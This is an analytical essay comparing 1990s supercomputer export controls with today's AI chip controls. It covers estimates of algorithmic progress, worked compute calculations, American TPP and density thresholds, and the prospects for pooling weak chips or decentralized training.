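Traditional supercomputers used custom-designed processors. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, manufacturers began building fast machines from many commercial microprocessors, the chips used in personal computers and office workstations. In their paper with Russian co-authors, Goodman and colleagues explain that these chips were hard to control because factories made each type in volumes of 100,000 or more, a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds of them, and owners replaced broken chips instead of sending them back to the maker for repair.

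The chips also improved quickly. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a September 1998 hearing, includes figures from William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. Factories were then making chips of roughly 500 MTOPS by the million and chips of 1,800 MTOPS by the tens of thousands. A single 1,800-MTOPS chip was more than nine times as fast as the machines the government had treated as supercomputers five years earlier.

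One way buyers could get around an export limit was to buy a small machine and expand it. Many designs let the owner add processor boards without the maker's help or knowledge, so a computer exported without a licence at below 2,000 MTOPS could later reach 5,000 or 6,000.

The other was to build a cluster, a group of separate computers that work on one problem over a network. IBM advertised that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Some of the software for spreading a program over several machines was in the public domain. GAO rated one type of PC from 1998 at 408 MTOPS, so on paper about seventeen of them would have added up to 7,000 MTOPS, one of the 1996 limits.

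A real cluster would have achieved less than that. Goodman and his Russian co-authors warned that hardware alone was nearly useless. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software for its parallel computers, and the hardest part of one model to obtain was a custom chip that passed messages between processors. So in the early 1990s a maker could still hope to withhold the links and the software. By 1998 this had changed too. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge of the controls, reported when it announced the follow-up study that better connecting devices had made high performance cheaper and easier to get. The 1995 study had given clusters little attention, so it may well have set the lower bound too low for work that is easily divided between machines.

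Some people proposed restricting the links between computers instead, by licensing switches, interface cards and fibre optics. Critics replied that these were cheap and that other countries sold them. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, American industry thought only some of the most advanced networking products could be controlled, because those were proprietary and needed the vendor's support.

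There is less evidence about how often anyone used these routes. GAO asked federal agencies for evidence that a country of concern had expanded an American machine in breach of the rules, and received none. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were clustering slower machines. There were also illegal sales. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

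### GAO's objections and the replies

GAO thought the government had weak evidence for relaxing the rules. It accepted that computers were improving fast, but it found no data or analysis in the 1995 study to show that machines below 7,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. For instance, the study suggested a very wide range, from 200 to several thousand units, for the number of sales after which makers lose track of a model. It also asserted that the cost of stopping leaks had become intolerable, without estimating that cost.

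GAO surveyed the market itself, however, and concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. American firms and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and their few competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls. The best computers that China, India and Russia had built themselves were believed to run at about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, apart from a Chinese claim of 13,000 that American officials could not confirm.

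Reinsch answered that the maker's nationality had become secondary. Thousands of American computers were already in use abroad, many of the countries that had them did not control re-export, and anyone could order some second-hand models over the internet. Goodman and colleagues had described controllability as partly subjective and had offered a method that others could rerun with better data.

GAO was right that the study's figures rested on judgement, but its survey of makers is not conclusive, because buyers can also get American machines from previous owners. GAO's inspection of company records supports the study on this point. One exporter told the auditors that it sold to foreign companies that resold to unknown users. The Bureau of Export Administration claimed that events had vindicated the 1995 study, which had predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available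 by 1997. But that was the easy part of the forecast, and the policy depended on the figure of 7,500.

GAO's other complaint was that the study had looked only at American uses of fast computers, although its terms required it to assess what countries of concern could do with them. Goodman replied that the government did not collect such data systematically. The 1995 report had said so and asked for the data, and the 1998 report complained that they were still missing. At the Senate hearing, GAO's Harold Johnson accepted that the study could not have included this assessment without information that only the government had. The failure was therefore mainly that of the government, which had relaxed the controls without doing its own threat analysis. The Defense Department insisted that it had considered the risks, but GAO found no document showing how.

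A June 1998 Department of Energy study, summarised by GAO, examined how faster computers would help countries develop nuclear weapons. It found that China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had data from their recent tests, could make use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers. By the 1995 estimate, the machines useful to India and Pakistan were already too common to control.

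Reinsch went further and told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that computers were "not a choke point" for making weapons. He said that the United States had built its existing tanks, aircraft and missiles with computers below 1,000 MTOPS, and that good test data and experience mattered more than speed. But the Defense Department's list of militarily critical technologies included high-performance computing. Reinsch was defending his own policy, and his examples are better evidence about weapons already in service than about those still to be designed.

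### What carries over to AI chips

The stated purpose of the controls has changed little since the 1990s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricts advanced chips because of their use in weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, as before, and adds high-tech surveillance. The three conditions of the 1995 study apply to these chips unchanged. So does the lower bound, which for AI would be the most compute that someone could assemble from hardware not under export controls. American rules also still rate chips mainly by a single figure for peak speed, now total processing performance (TPP). Like MTOPS, TPP on its own doesn't account for memory or interconnects.

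Inspections of AI hardware also share a problem with those of supercomputers. American officials could visit an exported computer to confirm that it was where the buyer had said, but GAO found that these visits did not show what the computer was doing. Experts could find out by examining its internal data, but this was expensive and intrusive. China did not admit inspectors until 1998.

In theory, seventeen office PCs could match the speed at which the 1996 rules required a licence for exports to China, so smuggling a few dozen machines could have defeated that control. Training a leading AI model takes far more than a few dozen AI chips.

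The need for fast links and memory probably protects export controls on AI chips better than it protected those on supercomputers. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and the best ones have fast links and stacks of high-bandwidth memory that an office PC lacks. But the links between processors were also the hardest part of a parallel computer to obtain in the early 1990s, and good ones were on the market by 1998.

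Few firms built supercomputers in the 1990s, but plants around the world made the microprocessors that could replace them, and the mass market paid for their improvement. With AI, the chip itself is the scarce part. However, only hundreds of computers above 10,000 MTOPS had been sold by 1998, while the world's stock of AI computing power is now equivalent to millions of chips. AI chips are therefore easier to stop at the factory than supercomputers were, but harder to track after they leave it.

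The 1990s controls also targeted uses whose computing requirements stayed fixed or fell. Engineers designed the American F-22 fighter with 958 MTOPS, and designing such an aircraft never came to require more. The compute used for leading AI models has instead grown as hardware has improved, so the gap between ordinary hardware and what leading developers use may last a long time. But a government that fears one particular capability is in much the same position as officials were in 1996, because ordinary computers are catching up with a fixed or falling requirement.

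## Does advanced AI need large amounts of computing power?

Developers put more compute into the leading AI models every year, yet reaching any fixed level of ability takes less compute every year. So the first premise in the argument for chip controls, that advanced AI needs large amounts of compute, holds for developers who want to lead, but only temporarily for those content to reach today's level a few years late. How long it holds for the second group matters a great deal to any control on chips, and the published estimates differ enormously.

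### What it takes to lead

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would take almost five months to complete the Grok 4 run. Frontier AI companies own or rent far more computing power than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres have a total capacity of about 1.7 million H100s.

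Most training compute figures for individual models are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI calculates compute from the size of a model and its training data when it knows both, and otherwise relies on indirect evidence. For example, comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a roughly ninefold range. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative.

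There seems to be no public figure for the computing power used to train the closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, which assumes the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of peak. The guess is based on how much computing power Anthropic could have set aside, so it isn't evidence of how much the company used.

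More compute in the final training run does not always produce a better model. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. xAI's Grok 4 had more data than any other model in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. However, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked methods its rivals had.

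These cases are good evidence against judging a model by the size of its final training run, but they do little to show that advanced AI can be built without large amounts of compute, because the final run is only part of what a leading developer needs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Part of that spending goes to serving customers, but companies that knew how to lead with little compute would be unlikely to spend so much.

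### How fast the requirement falls

OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Pilz and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. To separate better methods from cheaper chips, researchers count the computing operations needed to reach a given level of performance instead of the dollars. They call the fall in that number algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it.

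The most quoted estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to over 200 test results of language models on two standard collections of text, from 2012 to 2023, to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval of 5 to 14), a reduction of a little under threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures alongside this one, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

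*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, gives a much higher estimate. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, or standard tests, it identifies the first model to reach the score and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line fitted through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year. A mean weighted by the author's own judgement was 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.

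As a check, MIRI compared two models from the Qwen series. The newer model came out seven and a half months after the older one and used about a tenth of the compute, but did better on the tests. This implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell roughly 40-fold a year, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, gives a figure between these two. It relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

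C = k log F + b

In the equation log F = (C − b) / k, F is compute, C is capability, b is the quality of the methods, and k is how much capability increases when compute is multiplied by a given factor. If C stays fixed while b rises, the compute required falls, and it falls faster when k is small. The paper estimated that it falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 50. The interval is wide largely because the estimate depends on k, which the paper had to estimate from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

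### Why the estimates are so far apart

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining up to 2023, so they missed most of what developers have since gained from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason at length. MIRI's data run from 2023 to 2025 and include those gains.

MIRI was also measuring how fast others catch up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is possible and can train on a stronger model's outputs, and its compute figure excludes the compute used to build that model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to leave out models trained this way. MIRI included them, reasoning that followers will normally have stronger models to learn from. That seems the right choice for judging who can get a capability next, but the 60-fold rate does not apply to a developer with no stronger model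 to learn from.

The MIRI method probably gives too high an estimate as well. As a reader objected under the post, newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. And because the method picks the model that used the least compute at each score, any model whose compute has been underestimated will set the trend. The slopes for single scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with apparently far less, a difference too large to be a week's progress. After the objection, the author left out Grok 3 and one of the Llama models. The mean dropped to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16, which is a reason to prefer the median.

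The older estimate has a weakness too, because it falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's argument that, because of this, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

That review ends with a best guess of tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200. Threefold now looks too low for a developer who is catching up, and 60-fold looks like the upper end of a method that is biased upward. The data do little to narrow the range between those two figures.

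### Small developers may gain less

All these estimates assume that progress reduces the compute everybody needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with published estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total reduction was less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

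Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing progress depends on scale. They compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it displaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer and from a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, a decade of better methods might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips over the same decade.

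As Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP or below, and the paper extrapolates from them to scales several orders of magnitude higher. Even if the extrapolation is right, the finding implies less protection than it seems to. The large gains had already arrived by about 10^22 FLOP, and someone with a thousand good chips can do a few hundred times more computation than that. The need for compute would hold back hobbyists and university groups, but would do little to hold back a medium-sized company or a state.

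Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a limit on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, might itself slow progress in AI methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports this with a survey of past advances, which found that the largest took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, chip controls would be more effective, because a country short of chips would invent fewer of the methods that make up for the shortage. It could still copy methods invented elsewhere, so this benefit depends on how well the leaders keep their methods secret.

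### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real project. Suppose that a capability costs 10^26 FLOP to train today. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level. Suppose also that an actor owns 1,000 H100s and can run them for 100 days at 40% of a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

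The actor falls short by a factor of about 29. If the requirement R shrinks by a factor g each year and the actor's compute B stays the same, the capability comes within reach after t years:

t = log(R / B) / log(g)

The table gives t in years for three sizes of cluster.

| H100s | Requirement falls 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
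| 100 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The wait depends more on the rate of progress than on details of the hardware. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but an actor with 1,000 chips who could train entirely in that format would still wait about 2.4, 1.5 and 0.7 years. Taking away nine tenths of an actor's chips adds about two years to the wait at threefold progress, but only seven months at 60-fold.

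The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how long a freeze on newer chips would delay the actor. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. If the actor could replace its 1,000 chips at that pace on a constant budget, it would wait 2.3 years at threefold progress instead of 3.1. A control that limited it to old H100s would therefore add about nine months to the wait. At 60-fold progress, the control would add less than one month.

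In practice the actor might wait longer, since the calculation leaves out failed experiments and assumes that the actor learns each new method immediately. It might also shorten the wait by renting more chips. Budgets are growing too. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

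Leaders can still keep their lead, because better methods also let them build more capable models, which Pilz and colleagues describe as the performance effect. In the example, the actor with 1,000 chips waits 3.1 years if methods become three times as efficient each year. A leader that starts at 10^26 FLOP and multiplies its compute by five each year will by then be using about 140 times as much, with methods 29 times as efficient. With today's methods, training the leader's new model would take about 4,000 times as much compute as training the one the small actor has just matched.

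Greater efficiency does not seem to reduce demand for chips either. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that developers will respond to better methods by spending more on compute, both in dollars and as a share of the economy. If so, algorithmic progress will not remove the need for large amounts of computing power for developers who want to lead the field.

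Pilz and colleagues add several reasons the gap may be wider than in their basic model. The largest developers hire many of the best researchers, so they often find new methods first. Some design their own chips and get them for less money than outside customers do. When a new capability appears suddenly past some level of performance, only the leaders can sell it for a while. However, returns to compute may diminish quickly, which would let followers catch up. Even then, a leader may keep its customers because it has already built its models into products that people find hard to leave.

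A large lead in compute can be a short lead in time. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, both increase their compute fivefold a year, and both have equal access to new methods. If those methods make compute g times as effective each year, the rival reaches the leader's present level after log(10) / log(5g) years. That is about ten months if g is 3, eight if it is 6 and five if it is 60. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The claim that the leaders stay ahead is therefore probably right, but a government that holds a rival to a tenth of its own compute should expect to gain months.

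### When a lead protects anyone else

A few months' lead may be enough in fields where the better system wins. Pilz and colleagues give as examples automated trading, where a trader with a tiny speed advantage can take the whole profit, and law, where one side's argument has to beat the other's. Military competition can work the same way.

A lead can also protect others, but only if the leader uses the time to build defences. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until after release. More compute helps with defence even when the leader's model is no better than the attacker's, because the leader can run many more copies. In cybersecurity, the leader could check far more software for flaws than an attacker can.

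The lead doesn't matter when a capability becomes harmful at a fixed level and no better model can undo the harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very good model of proteins may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If the capability in the worked example were of this kind, the leader's 4,000-fold advantage would not protect anyone. The 3.1 years, or the 0.8, and the number of people who own 1,000 chips would matter instead.

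Some specialised models already need little computing power to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak could train it in about three days. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could play a crucial role in biological weapons. Controls on large clusters would not affect such tools.

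In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that any limit on training compute for general-purpose models has to come down as methods improve. The limit would then cover ever smaller clusters, and some proposals would restrict AI research as well for this reason. Barnett adds that control through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A single H100 would reach the 10^26 capability in about nine, six or two and a half years, depending on which rate in the table is used. The results of Gundlach and colleagues give reason to expect slower progress for such a small actor.

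### What longer reasoning changes

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but made each use of the model substantially more expensive. This shifts part of the compute requirement from training to inference.

The Qwen models show on a small scale how lower training compute can be traded for higher running costs. The newer model took a tenth of the training compute, but MIRI found it more expensive to run, because it costs about as much per word and writes many more words to reach an answer. MIRI's estimate includes the drop in training compute but not the rise in running costs. A reader objected that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the cost of a capability. The author replied that running costs are small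 compared with the budgets of many bad actors, and cited a paper in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each.

Which of them is right depends on how much work the user wants done. A bill of $24 hardly matters to a criminal who needs one exploit, as long as the model can produce it, but that cost adds up for a company or an army that wants millions of hard tasks done every day. Long reasoning therefore weakens the first premise as a claim about training but strengthens it as a claim about large-scale use.

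Barnett sees the same two possibilities for regulators. If a model trained with less compute than the legal limit becomes dangerous when it runs for long enough, governments would also have to monitor inference, which is much harder than monitoring training. But if dangerous amounts of reasoning take a lot of compute, they may be practical only in large clusters that governments would be monitoring anyway. Barnett also expects that models able to automate AI research could speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone. Having plenty of chips for inference would then reduce the number needed for training.

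Inference also makes different demands on the hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed, because a chip that does arithmetic quickly can still run agents poorly if its memory or links are slow.

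## Can ordinary hardware replace specialised AI chips?

The second premise of the argument for chip controls is that ordinary hardware cannot supply the compute that advanced AI needs. In practice, this is still true for training a leading model. Gaming cards can do the arithmetic well enough, but the chips in a large training run must also exchange results constantly, and gaming cards lack the fast connections this requires. The premise is weaker than it sounds, though, because a buyer can use many mediocre AI chips in place of fewer good ones, and researchers keep finding ways to reduce how much the chips need to exchange.

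### What sets an AI chip apart

Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The general-purpose processor in a personal computer runs varied instructions quickly, but it has few circuits for doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. A gaming card has many, because drawing images takes the same kind of arithmetic. Gaming cards and AI chips can both work at low precision, storing a number in 16 or 8 bits instead of the 32 or 64 that scientists usually use. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. In 8-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia introduced in 2022, reaches about a third of an H100's peak speed.

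The gap in memory is similar. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 3.3 terabytes a second. The gaming card has 24 gigabytes and reads it at about 1 terabyte a second. A chip that can't fetch numbers fast enough sits idle, however fast it can do arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed helps to show which of the two is limiting a system.

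Memory capacity matters because training must store several numbers for every weight. By a common rule of thumb, these together take up 16 bytes per weight. A model the size of the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need almost 11 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 134 H100s or 450 gaming cards.

The H100 and the RTX 4090 differ most in how fast they exchange data with other chips. H100s in the same server do so at up to 900 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's own connections. The RTX 4090 lacks these connections and must use the computer's expansion slot, at about 64 gigabytes a second.

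A large training run needs fast links between chips because no chip works alone. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and its members pass intermediate results to one another as they process their share of a batch of text. The groups then combine their changes to the model so that every copy stays the same. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a training run update each other several times a second.

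A buyer can therefore add chips to make up for slow arithmetic or small memory, but not for slow links, because each new chip also has to exchange data with the others. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that even on the best hardware, moving data between and within chips will limit training runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 40 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

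### Where American rules draw the line

The first American chip rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China with slower links and nearly the same arithmetic speed. This was legal, and the slowed links were still several times faster than a gaming card's. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the test for link speed, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it from the rule.

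The 2023 rule rates a chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations (trillions a second) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula doubles the number of multiply-accumulates. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length puts different formats on one scale. With each multiply-accumulate counted as two operations, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest one counts.

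Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by buying more chips that each fall below it. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres (older types of transistor don't count towards the area). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials wanted to lower the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but that the lower limit alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Density separates new designs from old ones. The H100 has a density of about 19. Nvidia's V100, a chip of almost the same size from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000, which is above the 1,600 limit, but a density of about 2.5.

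For chips that makers design or market for data centres, the 2023 limits are as follows:

| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Other chips face only a lighter requirement, advance notice, which applies at a TPP of 4,800 or more. A seller shipping these chips to China must tell the government at least 25 days beforehand, and the government may refuse. The RTX 4090 is fast enough to fall under this requirement.

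If a maker cut the H100 design into nine equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,760, well below 4,800, but would still need a full licence because its density would be 19. Ten equal chips would score 1,583 each and would not need one. But CSET points out that the rule adds up the TPP of all the chips on one circuit board. The buyer would therefore need ten separate boards, and the links between boards are generally slower than those within one.

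Nvidia then designed a chip to fit the new limits as well. The H20, also made for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for running finished models. The rule limited the chip's usefulness for training, as intended, but the added density limit didn't cover memory, so manufacturers could still improve that.

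A designer can also lie about a chip's performance. Most AI chip companies send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. In a later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described how hard it is for a foundry to check a customer's performance claims. Performance is hard to determine from a design file, and a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file at all.

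In 2023 the bureau told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a product above the limit. The 2025 rule therefore relies more on the production process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can verify themselves. It presumes that many advanced chips need a licence unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for them.

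### Many weak chips instead of fewer strong ones

As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes, export controls assume that a restricted buyer cannot pool weaker chips into the same amount of compute, but nothing in the controls ensures this. On paper, pooling is easy. If a weak chip has a fifth of an H100's speed, then

50,000 × 1/5 = 10,000 × 1

and 50,000 weak chips match 10,000 H100s. The 1990s had the same problem, when the lower bound of controllability depended on what buyers could assemble from uncontrolled parts.

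The real cost is higher than this calculation implies, first because of the links between chips. If we assume for simplicity that every chip holds a full copy of the model, the 50,000 weak chips must combine their results as often as the 10,000 H100s to finish in the same time, and each must send as much data as an H100 would. Each weak chip therefore needs links as fast as an H100's, even though it has only a fifth of the speed, and the network as a whole has to carry five times the traffic.

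A cluster of weaker chips can also use more electricity in total. If each chip draws half as much power as an H100 but the cluster needs five times as many, it uses two and a half times as much electricity. Breakdowns also become more frequent with more chips. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four hours, while one of 50,000 has a failure about every 53 minutes. A single failure can stop a tightly linked run until the operators replace the chip and reload the last saved copy of the model. Engineers can write software that works around failures and slow links, but that takes skilled people and time, especially for a chip that few others use.

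Suppose that, for all these reasons, the weak chips spend less of their time on useful work and average 25% of peak speed, compared with 40% for the H100s. The buyer then needs 80,000 weak chips instead of 50,000. This is wasteful, but a large company or a state could afford it, and Huawei already sells systems that join many weaker chips with fast links.

Weak AI chips are still specialised hardware. They can replace strong ones only if they have good links between them and plenty of memory, and few firms can make even these weaker chips. Gaming cards are a better test of whether ordinary hardware can do the job, because they are common. By peak speed, about 300,000 RTX 4090s would equal 100,000 H100s, and Nvidia sells gaming cards by the million. Supply would therefore not be the obstacle, but the links between cards very probably would be, unless the training method needed less communication.

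### Splitting a run between distant places

Distributed training means splitting one training run between sites that are far apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), by Kryś and colleagues, distinguishes two forms. In one, a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centres) trains a model across several of its own sites. In the other, a community of participants pools its computers over the internet.

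Companies are interested in the first form because it is easier to find one gigawatt of electricity in each of several places than several gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. This form should cause regulators little trouble, because the sites are still large, belong to a single company and are connected by dedicated fibre-optic cables. A rule would only have to count a company's sites together.

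The second form is much harder to police and to carry out. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* says internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Pluralis develops such training methods, so it has no reason to exaggerate the obstacle.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections. A typical home connection uploads 60 million bits a second. At that speed, exchanging 32 bits for each of the model's 671 billion weights, once in each direction, would take about eight days. This exchange would happen at every update, and DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates to train, so the full run would take about 5,000 years.

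Researchers have several ways to shorten this:

- **Exchange less often.** In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Its inventors went up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold.
- **Send less each time.** Sites can round each number to 8 or 4 bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.
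- **Exchange while computing.** A later version of DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time, while the chips carry on working.
- **Split the model.** Each computer holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next, so that machines with little memory can join. As the layers get wider, the arithmetic grows with the square of the width but the communication only in proportion to it, so large models suffer less from slow connections.

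Exchanging results every 500 steps, at 4 bits instead of 32, would cut the 5,000 years to about 15 months. That still assumes that every participant can hold the whole model in memory, which no gaming card can do.

These savings require extra compute. Epoch AI cites results in which spreading training from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site. Nobody has tested most of these methods at large scale or all together, but Epoch AI believes that enough of them will work that slow connections won't be the main limit on such runs for some time.

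Later stages of training are easier to distribute. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, the model makes many attempts at a problem and a program scores them. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and separate computers can do that with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with over 800 computers, starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights. The computers producing attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. So if developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, a smaller part of training will depend on fast links.

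### How large these runs have become

INTELLECT-1, also from Prime Intellect, has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Its training compute was about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, using the common approximation of 6 × weights × tokens. Epoch AI lists it among the three largest pretraining runs over the internet that were finished or well advanced as of the end of 2025. The other two are an 8-billion-weight model from Pluralis and a 40-billion-weight model from Nous Research. None of the three used more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a small Chinese coding model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained with similar compute.

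The largest run under way at the start of 2026 was training Covenant72B, Covenant AI's model with 72 billion weights. Training it on 20 tokens per weight, a widely used ratio, would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, no more than the largest earlier runs used. Covenant AI's network had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, equivalent to about 2,250 H100s running at 40% of their peak. A leading data centre was about 300 times as fast as the network.

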